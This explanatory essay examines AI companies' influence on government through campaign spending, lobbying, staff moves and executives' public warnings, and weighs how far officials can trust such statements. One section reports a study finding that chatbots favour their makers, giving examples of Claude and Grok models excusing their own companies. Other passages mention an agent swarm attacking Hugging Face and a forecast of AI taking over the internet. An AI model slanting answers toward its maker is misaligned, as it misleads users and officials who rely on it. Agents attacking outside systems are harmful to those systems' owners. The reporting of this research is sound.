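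Neither side did well in November. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The industry's largest spending in a competitive race was the $4.8 million that two of the network's super PACs spent on Darline Graham, a Republican who ran for the Senate in South Carolina and lost. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, although it had lost its own most expensive race.

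White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Her figures combine the two industries, so they don't show how AI money did alone. Republicans also did badly overall that night, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger about data centres helped the Democrats.

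A donor who wants a grateful legislator gets one more reliably by backing a candidate who is certain to win. A large campaign against one politician may also frighten others. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described Leading the Future's strategy in July as punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules. Election results do not record any bills that legislators quietly drop after watching what happened to Bores. However, Bores told The Intercept that the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

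Some of the spending was also hard to trace. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

### Changing jobs

People who move from AI companies into government also bring their company's outlook with them, and those who move the other way take their government contacts. Michael Kratsios left the AI company Scale AI to direct the White House science office in 2025. Dean Ball worked in that office that year, helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, and later joined OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, moved to Anthropic. In Britain, Rishi Sunak, who hosted the first global AI summit as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, and the former chancellor George Osborne joined OpenAI.

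Nobody seems to have a good count of such moves. Birhane and colleagues found ten cases in their 100 articles: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, the official still owned a stake in a company while in office. The French case was Cédric O, a former digital minister known as a critic of the technology industry. He then became involved with the start-up Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU AI Act that would have helped it. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees also brought up his case.

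Hardly anyone outside the companies has trained a frontier model, so a government testing office that refused to hire from industry would have trouble understanding what it was testing. Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making models do what people want, later headed AI safety at Kelly's institute. The more worrying effect of these moves may be on officials who have not left government yet. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected companies to be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules, and an official who hopes for such a job has a reason not to annoy them.

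### The president's guests

A company with access to the president can skip most of this, particularly when so much AI policy comes from executive orders. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) described the industry's reception at the White House as warm, even as its leaders prepared for a Democratic Congress. No law requires anyone to publish what Huang or Altman says to Trump in private, and opponents have no right to reply as they do in notice-and-comment rulemaking.

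Some of those with access have given money. Amazon, Google and Meta each contributed $1 million to Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and so did Altman personally. Birhane and colleagues put Musk's donations to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election at $250 million. Later in 2025, Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC. Brockman represented OpenAI at the White House lunch in September 2026, but Amodei was there too. Any administration would want to talk to the heads of the largest AI companies, so the donations may have bought goodwill more than an invitation.

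### Universities and think tanks

Officials who distrust companies often turn to academics, many of whom depend on the same companies. By 2021 industry was building 96% of the largest AI models, up from 11% in 2010, according to a 2023 study in Science by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. About 70% of new American PhDs in AI were going into industry. University researchers who want to study the largest models need a company's computing power or permission, which gives them some reason to choose questions the company likes.

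AI companies can influence the rules without changing anyone's mind. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can simply support people whose sincere beliefs already suit them. A scholar who believes regulation slows innovation will write much the same papers with or without a grant, but the grant means officials will read more of them. So officials cannot conclude from a researcher's honesty that money has not distorted the debate.

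Money from people worried about AI works in the same way. The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed, gave the think tank RAND more than $15 million in 2023, and Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI that year. The foundation also provided the $55 million that set up CSET, and reporters found that it was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had also invested in Anthropic. Wei was a fellow at RAND when he studied capture, and Birhane's laboratory takes money from foundations critical of large technology companies. These ties do not make their findings wrong. However, American think tanks do not have to disclose their donors, so officials often cannot tell who paid for the advice they are reading.

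### What chatbots say about their makers

AI models themselves may also influence policy. Legislators' staff, journalists and voters now ask chatbots about the news, including news about the companies that make them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether the models are impartial. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan before collecting the data so that they could not later choose a method to suit the results.

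The researchers collected 206 negative stories about seven AI companies, mostly from the New York Times and the technology forum Hacker News between April 2024 and April 2026. Four experts on AI policy and journalism suggested stories that the search missed. The researchers then asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss the stories, using 25 prompts, and scored how favourable the answers were.

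A model might be favourable about every company, and some companies' scandals might be less serious than others', so the researchers measured whether a model was *differentially* favourable to its maker. Suppose, using invented scores from 0 to 1, that a company's models average 0.5 on stories about their maker and 0.4 on stories about rivals. If other companies' models average 0.4 on both sets of stories, the company's own models favour it by 0.1. If the other models also average 0.5 on stories about that company, those stories are probably milder, and there is no sign of favouritism.

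Finke and Casper found strong evidence of favouritism in models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, but not in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. If the first four companies' models were impartial, results like these would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. This split does not match what the chief executives say about risk, since Musk, Amodei and Altman run three of the four companies in the first group, while Hassabis's Google is in the second with Meta.

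The effect was modest. On a scale where 1 would mean complete praise for the maker and complete condemnation of everyone else, xAI's models scored 0.15. The researchers point out that no usable model could get close to 1, so 0.15 is larger than it looks. In one of the most extreme answers, a Claude model considered a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and advised the user against any significant change to their relationship with the company. A Grok model responded to a report that Grok had been checking Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. It said no changes were needed and praised xAI for being open about the problem.

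A reader would probably not notice this in a single conversation, and each model gives similar answers to millions of people. But the study does not show that any company did it on purpose. Finke and Casper consider three explanations: developers intended it, it is a side effect of training choices made for other reasons, or the models have developed a goal that nobody gave them. Such a side effect could arise, for instance, if a company's models learn from documents in which it explains its side of a controversy. The stories were mostly about scandals rather than bills, and nobody has yet tested whether such answers change what an official does. The companies have since released newer models. But an official's staff could easily avoid the problem by not asking Claude to summarise Anthropic's draft bill, or ChatGPT to assess OpenAI's.

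### Companies that lobby against each other

Ball argues that large technology firms have often turned existing regulations to their advantage, rather than asking for new ones to shut out competitors, as in the usual account of regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues' interviews partly support him. Only three of the 17 interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One of the three said building such barriers was not yet a goal, because developers had not yet made their products commercially successful. Another said the idea made no sense when training a model costs a billion dollars, since that keeps small competitors out anyway. The first reason is now out of date, but the second is stronger than it was in 2024.

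In a Washington Examiner column, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) agrees that "capture" is the wrong word but thinks the truth is worse. He argues that the industry does not need to capture the rules because it is "the father of the regulations". That fairly describes Anthropic's draft bill and the safety frameworks that became state law. But AI companies often propose rules that other AI companies strongly oppose.

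Anthropic has asked for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, so part of the $7.5 million in lobbying that POGO counted paid for lobbyists to work against each other. Campaign Legal Center's $180 million total likewise includes money from donors to both of the opposing super PAC networks. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", because Public First had outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one in the most expensive race of the year. Opposing efforts can also come from within a single company. OpenAI supported the amended RAISE Act in 2025, and its president then helped pay for a campaign against the man who wrote the bill.

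Stigler's theory assumes that the companies in an industry want the same thing. When they disagree, each has a reason to expose the weaknesses in the others' arguments, so officials hear points that a united industry would have kept quiet. His theory should therefore work best when companies agree. For example, OpenAI, Google, Meta and, on stricter conditions, Anthropic all want Congress to replace at least some state AI laws with a federal standard. The state legislators who would lose their powers have no super PAC of comparable size.

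## How much does industry influence change what governments decide?

AI companies spend heavily on trying to influence officials, and officials sometimes do what the companies want, but the spending may not be the reason. A legislator may have already agreed with OpenAI or Meta, or may have responded to pressure from voters, a governor or the White House. Researchers can count how often companies lobby, comment and testify, but they have much more trouble showing that a decision would have been different without those efforts.

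### What it takes to prove capture

In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to try to abolish the new commission that regulated the industry. Olney expected the commission to become increasingly inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that the letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted, and is not evidence of what the commission then did.

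Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss of Harvard Business School think that anyone who alleges capture should show three things:

1. A definition of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Action by the industry that it intended to cause the shift, and that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

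An industry's gain from a rule is not enough to show capture, because the rule may also serve the public, or officials may have made a mistake. Even a long series of decisions that match an industry's wishes may have an innocent explanation, and *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) calls the field's standards of evidence "rather low". Carpenter and Moss think the American case that comes closest to meeting all three conditions is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' entry to the market until Congress abolished it, but they have some doubts even about that case.

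Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers could use the laws Congress has passed and the courts have upheld as the measure of the public interest. An agency would then be captured if industry pressure made it depart from those laws. This doesn't help much with frontier AI, because Congress has not yet passed a law on it that an agency could depart from.

New York's RAISE Act shows how hard the third condition is to meet. The late changes moved the law towards what the industry wanted, above all by removing the ban on releasing dangerous models. Someone who thinks the ban served the public can argue that the first two conditions are met. But Governor Hochul may also have wanted New York's law to match California's, or to avoid a fight with President Trump over state AI laws. The public record does not show how much these motives, rather than the industry's campaign, led to the changes.

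Capture can also be weak or strong. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the industry has made a rule worse but the public is still better off than with no rule, and strong if the public would do better to scrap the rule or replace it entirely. When Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", he may have been right about whom it would favour, but he would still need to show that such a law would be worse than none.

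Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases of capture, because they see many false alarms and consider those worse. The standard is especially likely to miss cultural capture, which can happen without anyone in the industry planning it.

### Comments on federal rules

Some of the best evidence on influence comes from notice-and-comment rulemaking, because researchers can compare the final rule with the proposal and with what outsiders asked for.

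*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters had asked for, but showed no such tendency for other commenters. The rules averaged only about fifty comments each, so most were probably obscure, and Stigler's theory would predict that companies do best on obscure rules. The agencies may also have had good reasons to listen to businesses. In a later survey, 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which businesses can often afford to supply.

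Alexander Love (2026), in *Hearing, Not Heeding*, studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it had made no corresponding change to the binding text. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which discusses Love's work, reports that agencies often cited comments they had rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record they can defend in court. An agency may therefore cite a company many times without changing the rule in response. Some comments that led to no change may still have succeeded, because a company that likes the proposed text will ask the agency to keep it.

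In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) broke EPA proposals into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. They then used a language model to match 70,075 comments from 36 rulemakings to the obligations they addressed. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest.

That may not be evidence of influence, because controversial rules attract more comments and may also change more for reasons unrelated to the comments. In the invented example below, an agency ignores every comment on two rules, each with 100 obligations.

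| | Obligations with many comments | Other obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial rule, 70% revised | 35 of 50 revised | 35 of 50 revised |
| Routine rule, 30% revised | 3 of 10 revised | 27 of 90 revised |
| Both rules together | 38 of 60 revised (63%) | 62 of 140 revised (44%) |

Combining the two rules produces a gap of 19 percentage points, even though the comments had no effect. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, those with many comments had 1.54 times the odds of revision, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87, so comments might have made no difference or might have more than doubled the odds. Which side commenters took also made little difference. The EPA revised 62.3% of the obligations that someone had opposed and 68.3% of those that someone had supported.

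Most of the revisions changed obligations that no commenter had addressed, which suggests that agencies mostly change their rules for other reasons. However, more than half of EPA comments exist only as attachments, and Fan and Yao could include only a sample of these. Organisations often send their comments as attachments, so companies may have asked for some of the revisions that appeared unprompted.

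None of these methods can detect influence that occurred before the agency published its proposal. A company that persuades officials at that stage has no need to ask for changes later.

### What lobbying buys

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Karam Kang, 2016) studied all the federal energy legislation considered by the Congress of 2007–2008 and the energy industry's lobbying on it. Kang estimated a model in which companies choose how much to spend for or against each policy. She found that lobbying had only a very small effect on whether a policy passed, but earned an average return of over 130%.

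Lobbying can be profitable even if it rarely changes what governments decide, because the stakes are so large. Suppose a bill would be worth $500 million to a company, and spending $1 million on lobbying raises its chance of passing by half a percentage point. The company gains $2.5 million on average, a return of 150%, but in 199 cases out of 200 the outcome would have been the same without the lobbying. The rapid growth in AI companies' lobbying budgets shows that they expect lobbying to be profitable, which is weaker evidence of their influence over government than it seems.

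Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) found a much higher return. They estimated that companies gained about $220 for every dollar they spent lobbying for a 2004 tax break on foreign profits. They attributed the entire tax break to the lobbying, so their estimate is too high if Congress might have passed it anyway.

Researchers can study access to officials by experiment, which they can rarely do with changes in law. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. The group told a random selection of the offices that these people were donors. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices. The experiment measured only who got a meeting, so it cannot show whether donors got anything else.

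### Who brings evidence on AI

Tran and colleagues studied what evidence people supply when they comment on AI. They found 40 federal dockets that dealt largely with AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. A docket is the file an agency keeps on a proposed rule or a request for information. These dockets held 13,698 public comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664. They used a language model to find the citations in each comment, then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

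A business comment of typical length had about four citations. At equal length, comments from civil society groups had 2.32 times as many and comments from universities 2.40 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, many of which represent those same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies write from experience and leave the legal case to their associations.

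They had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as researchers had found with the food industry. Instead, just 38 commenters made 54.8% of all self-citations: 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

When businesses cited their own research, 64.1% of the citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 48.6% for civil society groups and 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 75 of 117 citations, so a few companies could account for it, and AI researchers of all kinds routinely release preprints. Universities' own work made up 40.3% of the research they cited, compared with 15.6% for businesses. These figures, from Tran and colleagues' own data, contradict the researchers' statement that businesses refer to their own research most often.

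Companies supplied less technical evidence in their comments than every group except individuals. One would expect them to supply the most if they were using comments to achieve information capture, so Tran and colleagues doubt that comments alone produce it. They think the risk lies more with the few organisations that keep citing themselves, and note that companies have much larger advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

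This is a useful corrective, but it does not fully test Wagner's theory. She worried about companies overwhelming an agency with material, whereas Tran and colleagues compared comments of equal length and left out the supplementary attachments. A frontier developer's most persuasive evidence may also come from unpublished tests of its own models and so need no citation. The business category covers every kind of company, so it provides little evidence about OpenAI or Google in particular.

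Some civil society comments may not be independent of business either. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues studied federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016. They found that non-profits were more likely to comment on the same rules as a company shortly after it had given them money, and that their comments resembled the company's more closely than other non-profits' comments did. An official who reads the same argument from a company and a charity may think that two independent sources agree.

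Tran and colleagues could not measure whether any of this evidence affected a rule, because many of the dockets have never led to a regulation.

### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 allows a better comparison of companies' requests with what a government wrote. The White House science office invited comments in February and March 2025, and NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 of them.

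Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, sorted the comments with a language model and read 45 closely. They discarded comments that were off-topic or too vague. Of those left, only 16 came from large technology companies, a group they defined broadly enough to include Uber and Verizon. Another 249 came from smaller technology companies and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else, mainly individuals, universities, advocacy groups and trade associations. The balance was very different in an Australian consultation that *Lost in Translation* (2025) describes, where firms sent 23.7% of the submissions and individuals 36%.

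*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the submissions with the finished plan using topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to appear together. Most comments came from individuals, who mostly worried about AI's effects on their lives, while other groups were more interested in how to develop it. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development.

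However, documents on the same topic can take different positions. A company that wants Congress to override state AI laws and a campaigner who wants to protect them will use many of the same words. Karakanta and colleagues' method therefore shows what the administration chose to write about, but not whose side it took. Comparing individual requests with the plan's text gives a more mixed picture.

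| Request | Companies that made it | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta | No override; agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds |
| Support open models | Meta, IBM | Support for open models |
| Make it easier to build energy infrastructure | Amazon | Faster permits for data centres and plans to expand the power grid |
| Require safety tests if models pose serious national security risks | Anthropic | Government evaluations in partnership with companies, with no duty to take part |
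| Tighten export controls on chips | Anthropic | Stronger enforcement and some new controls |
| Allow training on copyrighted material | OpenAI, Google | Nothing |
| Oppose foreign rules that burden AI | Google | A promise to promote innovation-friendly rules abroad |

Companies got much of what they wanted, but mostly where the administration already agreed with them. President Trump's January 2025 order for the plan had already set the aims of American dominance and avoiding unnecessary burdens on companies. Tech Brew (2025) noted that the administration had held these priorities from the start. Companies then wrote their submissions to fit. Washington Technology's *Inside industry’s wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) found that many of the submissions' themes matched the administration's optimistic, pro-industry position, and quoted OpenAI agreeing with the administration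 that AI creates "prosperity and freedom worth fighting for". In this case the government may have influenced the companies' requests more than the companies influenced the plan.

The companies also disagreed with one another. Carvão and colleagues found that Meta opposed export controls on open models, while Anthropic wanted restrictions on some model weights. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI pushed for speed, IBM and Microsoft put more emphasis on trust, and Anthropic was almost alone in asking for binding safety measures. Their requests varied so much that almost any plan would have pleased at least one company. The economist Roger Noll made a similar point about research on capture in general, arguing that because every regulation redistributes income, anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find some.

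The requests that failed are more informative. OpenAI and Google did not get a promise on copyright, although the administration was friendly to both. Three companies wanted state laws overridden, and the plan did not give them that either. Leaving copyright out may still have suited OpenAI and Google better than it suited artists. Hundreds of commenters had opposed AI companies' use of creative work, but the companies could continue unless a court stopped them.

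The plan was also only a statement of intentions. It called for stronger export controls, but earlier that month the administration had cleared the way for Nvidia to resume selling one of its restricted chips to China. Judging Anthropic's influence by the plan's text would therefore overstate it.

### What companies told Brussels

Researchers need to know how a company's wishes differed from everyone else's before they can show that it moved a law towards them. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, measured such differences using a consultation that the European Commission held in 2020, the year before it proposed the AI Act. They analysed 505 submissions from organisations in the EU. Respondents had rated several worries about AI and possible legal requirements from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important").

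| | Average concern about AI | Average support for strict requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |

Businesses were less worried and wanted looser rules, especially in countries with strong commercial AI sectors. But their average of 4.18 means that most still thought it important for the law to set requirements on matters such as human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy. Technology companies were slightly less worried than other businesses but wanted similarly strict rules.

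When everyone's wishes are this close, the final law is weak evidence of who had more influence. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which both the average company and the average campaign group had wanted. Companies and campaign groups differed more over details that a five-point scale cannot capture, such as whether companies could assess their own compliance. Calling oversight "very important" in a questionnaire also commits an organisation to little. Tallberg and colleagues measured what organisations said they wanted in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and did not try to measure what those organisations achieved.

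### Tracing a chief executive's words

Congressional hearings are one of the few places where researchers can watch lawmakers respond to chief executives. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses, including Altman and Amodei, gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach identified three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies need to lead it to protect American values.

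The senators sometimes left out the witnesses' caveats. Altman said OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also said he did not expect a pause in AI development, although some of the experts who testified had called for one.

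But it is hard to tell who was influencing whom. One of Leach's examples is the claim that the AI genie is out of the bottle, which Senator Cory Booker made at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Nvidia's chief scientist made at the third, that September. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed the call for a pause. Senators and companies may have been repeating what many Americans already believed about technology.

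Leach did not try to measure the hearings' effect on legislation, and later events do not suggest that industry simply controlled the outcome. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for powerful AI models in September 2023, four months after Altman had suggested licences to their subcommittee. Altman may well have influenced their proposal, but Congress never passed it.

Researchers have measured who comments on AI policy, what they cite, how they frame the subject and how much they spend on lobbying. They have mostly had to infer the effect on decisions from similarities between what companies wanted and what governments did. Inferring influence is harder for chief executives' statements than for written comments, because a comment usually addresses a particular proposal, and in formal rulemaking the agency has to respond if the comment is significant. An essay or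 speech may not address a particular proposal, and officials can ignore it or adopt its ideas without saying so.

Chief executives also tend to speak when many others are saying similar things. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all proposed outside testing in mid-2026, just after Claude Mythos had alarmed governments. If Congress requires such testing, it could be responding to any of them or to the model itself. Private conversations, such as Hassabis's with the administration, make the order of public events unreliable evidence of influence. And if an executive persuades a senator not to introduce a bill, there is no text to study.

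Anthropic's draft bill may eventually provide a better test, because Politico published it before Congress had passed anything. Researchers could compare its clauses with those of a final law and with the FRONTIER Act as it stood before the draft appeared. They would still have to check where each clause came from, because Anthropic copied the draft's thresholds for blocking a model from California law, and a federal law could contain the same numbers without Anthropic's influence.

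## Should governments act on what AI executives say?

Nobody can say exactly how much chief executives have influenced governments, but officials still have to decide how to respond when one calls for a law or says none is needed. Politicians, campaigners and academics disagree about what officials should do, often because they are thinking of different parts of the same speech.

### Facts, forecasts and requests

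In his September essay, Amodei reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, predicted that a more capable swarm might take over the internet within six to twelve months, and asked for limits on the pace of AI development. The attack is a factual claim that Hugging Face can confirm or deny. The takeover is a forecast, so officials can judge only his reasoning and his record until the twelve months have passed. The limits are a policy request, and whether to grant it depends on their downsides, who would bear them and what else might work, but running an AI company does not make anyone an expert on those questions.

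An official can accept an executive's factual claims and reject his policy conclusions. Amodei begins his June essay by comparing governments to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that four years ago models could barely write a coherent line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the big AI developers. He concludes that governments should hurry. Someone else could agree about the code and conclude that governments this slow should not regulate AI, because their rules would be obsolete by the time they passed.

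Huang also combines a factual claim with a request when he says that the market punishes unsafe products and that no new laws are needed. The market might punish such products, but not enough to make new laws unnecessary.

### The people who see the models first

One argument for heeding executives is that they learn what a model can do before officials do. Another is that a warning about their own product may cost them sales, which would make it more credible. A government that waits to see the danger for itself may also act too late.

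In September 2026, warnings about AI persuaded many members of Congress that the government should act, though the warnings came from employees rather than executives. Jacob Coxon, an engineer who resigned from Anthropic that month, had worked for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. His resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the post brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate together on one bill. A House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." OpenAI responded that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules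 after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

The Trump administration seems to have changed its mind about AI oversight mainly because of a model. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how, less than a year later, the same office was preparing to review models before release. By then, the National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. Officials who can test a model themselves have much less need to rely on what its maker says.

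AI executives see their companies' models before outsiders do, so they are well placed to report what those models did. This early access helps them less in predicting how next year's models will affect the world, as their mixed forecasting records suggest, and hardly at all in choosing laws.

Officials can act on a forecast without first settling whether it is right. *Big bang, low bar*, a philosophical essay on public discussion of risk, argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. The threshold also depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI catastrophe would cost $20 trillion. A testing law that costs $10 billion and cuts the chance of catastrophe by a tenth is worth having if that chance is above 0.5%. A slowdown that costs $1 trillion and halves the chance is worth having only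 if the chance is above 10%. An official who puts the chance at 3% should therefore want the tests but not the slowdown. She could agree with Amodei about testing even if she believed he exaggerates the danger several times over.

The same calculation shows where the "low bar" can mislead. If the tests would not catch anything, no probability of harm is high enough to justify them, so governments still need to ask whether a rule would work, however frightening the forecast.

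### Discounting interested parties

Others would give executives' statements little weight because their companies gain or lose by what officials decide. But a motive for saying something does not make it false, and the same doubt has to apply to reassurances. One common reassurance is that countries can safely do without AI rules, or must do without them to stay ahead of China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds that both companies and governments use it to justify dismantling oversight. It examines whether a lead in AI lasts, whether regulation slows innovation and whether deregulation makes a country more secure, and concludes that giving up oversight for speed would fail even as a national security policy.

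Officials also cannot tell from a general discount which way to correct executives' statements. On 5 October 2026 two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to the administration about the origins of its June executive order on AI. 李 summarises their account, which relies on press reports, in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, a Chinese-language report on the letter. According to that account, the Office of the National Cyber Director had drafted a mandatory scheme in May under which the government would evaluate each frontier model for 60 days, a limited group of users would then test it for 75 days, and officials could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. After executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, the scheme became voluntary and covered less. Zuckerberg and Musk then reportedly raised their own concerns with Trump, and the testing window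 shrank from 90 days to 30.

If this is right, Anthropic objected to a mandatory scheme only weeks before Amodei publicly asked for one. The company may have objected to the draft's details rather than to mandatory rules in principle, and the senators asked for the drafts and correspondence that could show which. But an official who assumed that companies warning of danger wanted strict rules would have corrected in the wrong direction that month.

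There are better reasons to doubt a forecast than the forecaster's motives. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that people should lower their estimates of near-term catastrophe because 60 years of AI research had produced no recursive self-improvement and no systems that strategically worked against their makers. For most of those years, however, no AI system could have done either, so the absence of both is very weak evidence. The paper also concedes that its evidence stops in 2025 and cannot rule out a later acceleration. Claude's growing share of Anthropic's own research has since weakened the paper's argument about self-improvement.

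### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

Some critics go further and treat the warnings themselves as a plan to control the rules. In October 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that he wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns.

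David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). His argument has roughly four premises: Anthropic exaggerates the danger, the exaggeration leads states to pass laws, those laws hurt start-ups more than they hurt Anthropic, and Anthropic intends this.

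Anthropic's first replies were mostly about its relationship with the administration. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company was "extremely lined up" with the government in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei said in a statement that Anthropic, the administration and leaders of both parties "want the same thing", which was for the technology to benefit Americans and for America to lead in building it (quoted in Crypto News Navigator's *Anthropic CEO refutes inaccurate claims from Trump's AI czar*). He also agreed with views Vice President JD Vance had expressed, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). None of this answers the charge of regulatory capture, since a company can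 share the government's aims and still want rules that favour itself.

Amodei's better reply, in the same statement, was that the main duties in SB 53, the state law Anthropic had just supported, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and so could hardly crush start-ups. Sacks's claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for the states' activity is also weak. State legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills by that March, and Scott Wiener had written SB 1047 before Anthropic took any position on it. Sacks's claim about Anthropic's intentions is harder to refute, because almost anything a company does to promote a rule would be consistent with it. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups have their own reasons to oppose regulation.

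A newer version of the charge does not involve start-ups. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly". That may be true, but it would be just as true if all of Amodei's warnings were correct.

Critics on the other side think the companies' influence has produced too little regulation. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that companies persuaded the US government to let industry expertise lead, and that much of the industry then fought SB 1047, a narrow bill, as hard as it could. Either kind of capture would show up in a law's text, so officials who suspect it should compare the clauses a company proposes with the alternatives, but they shouldn't ignore a report that a model has broken into a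 computer system just because they suspect capture.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

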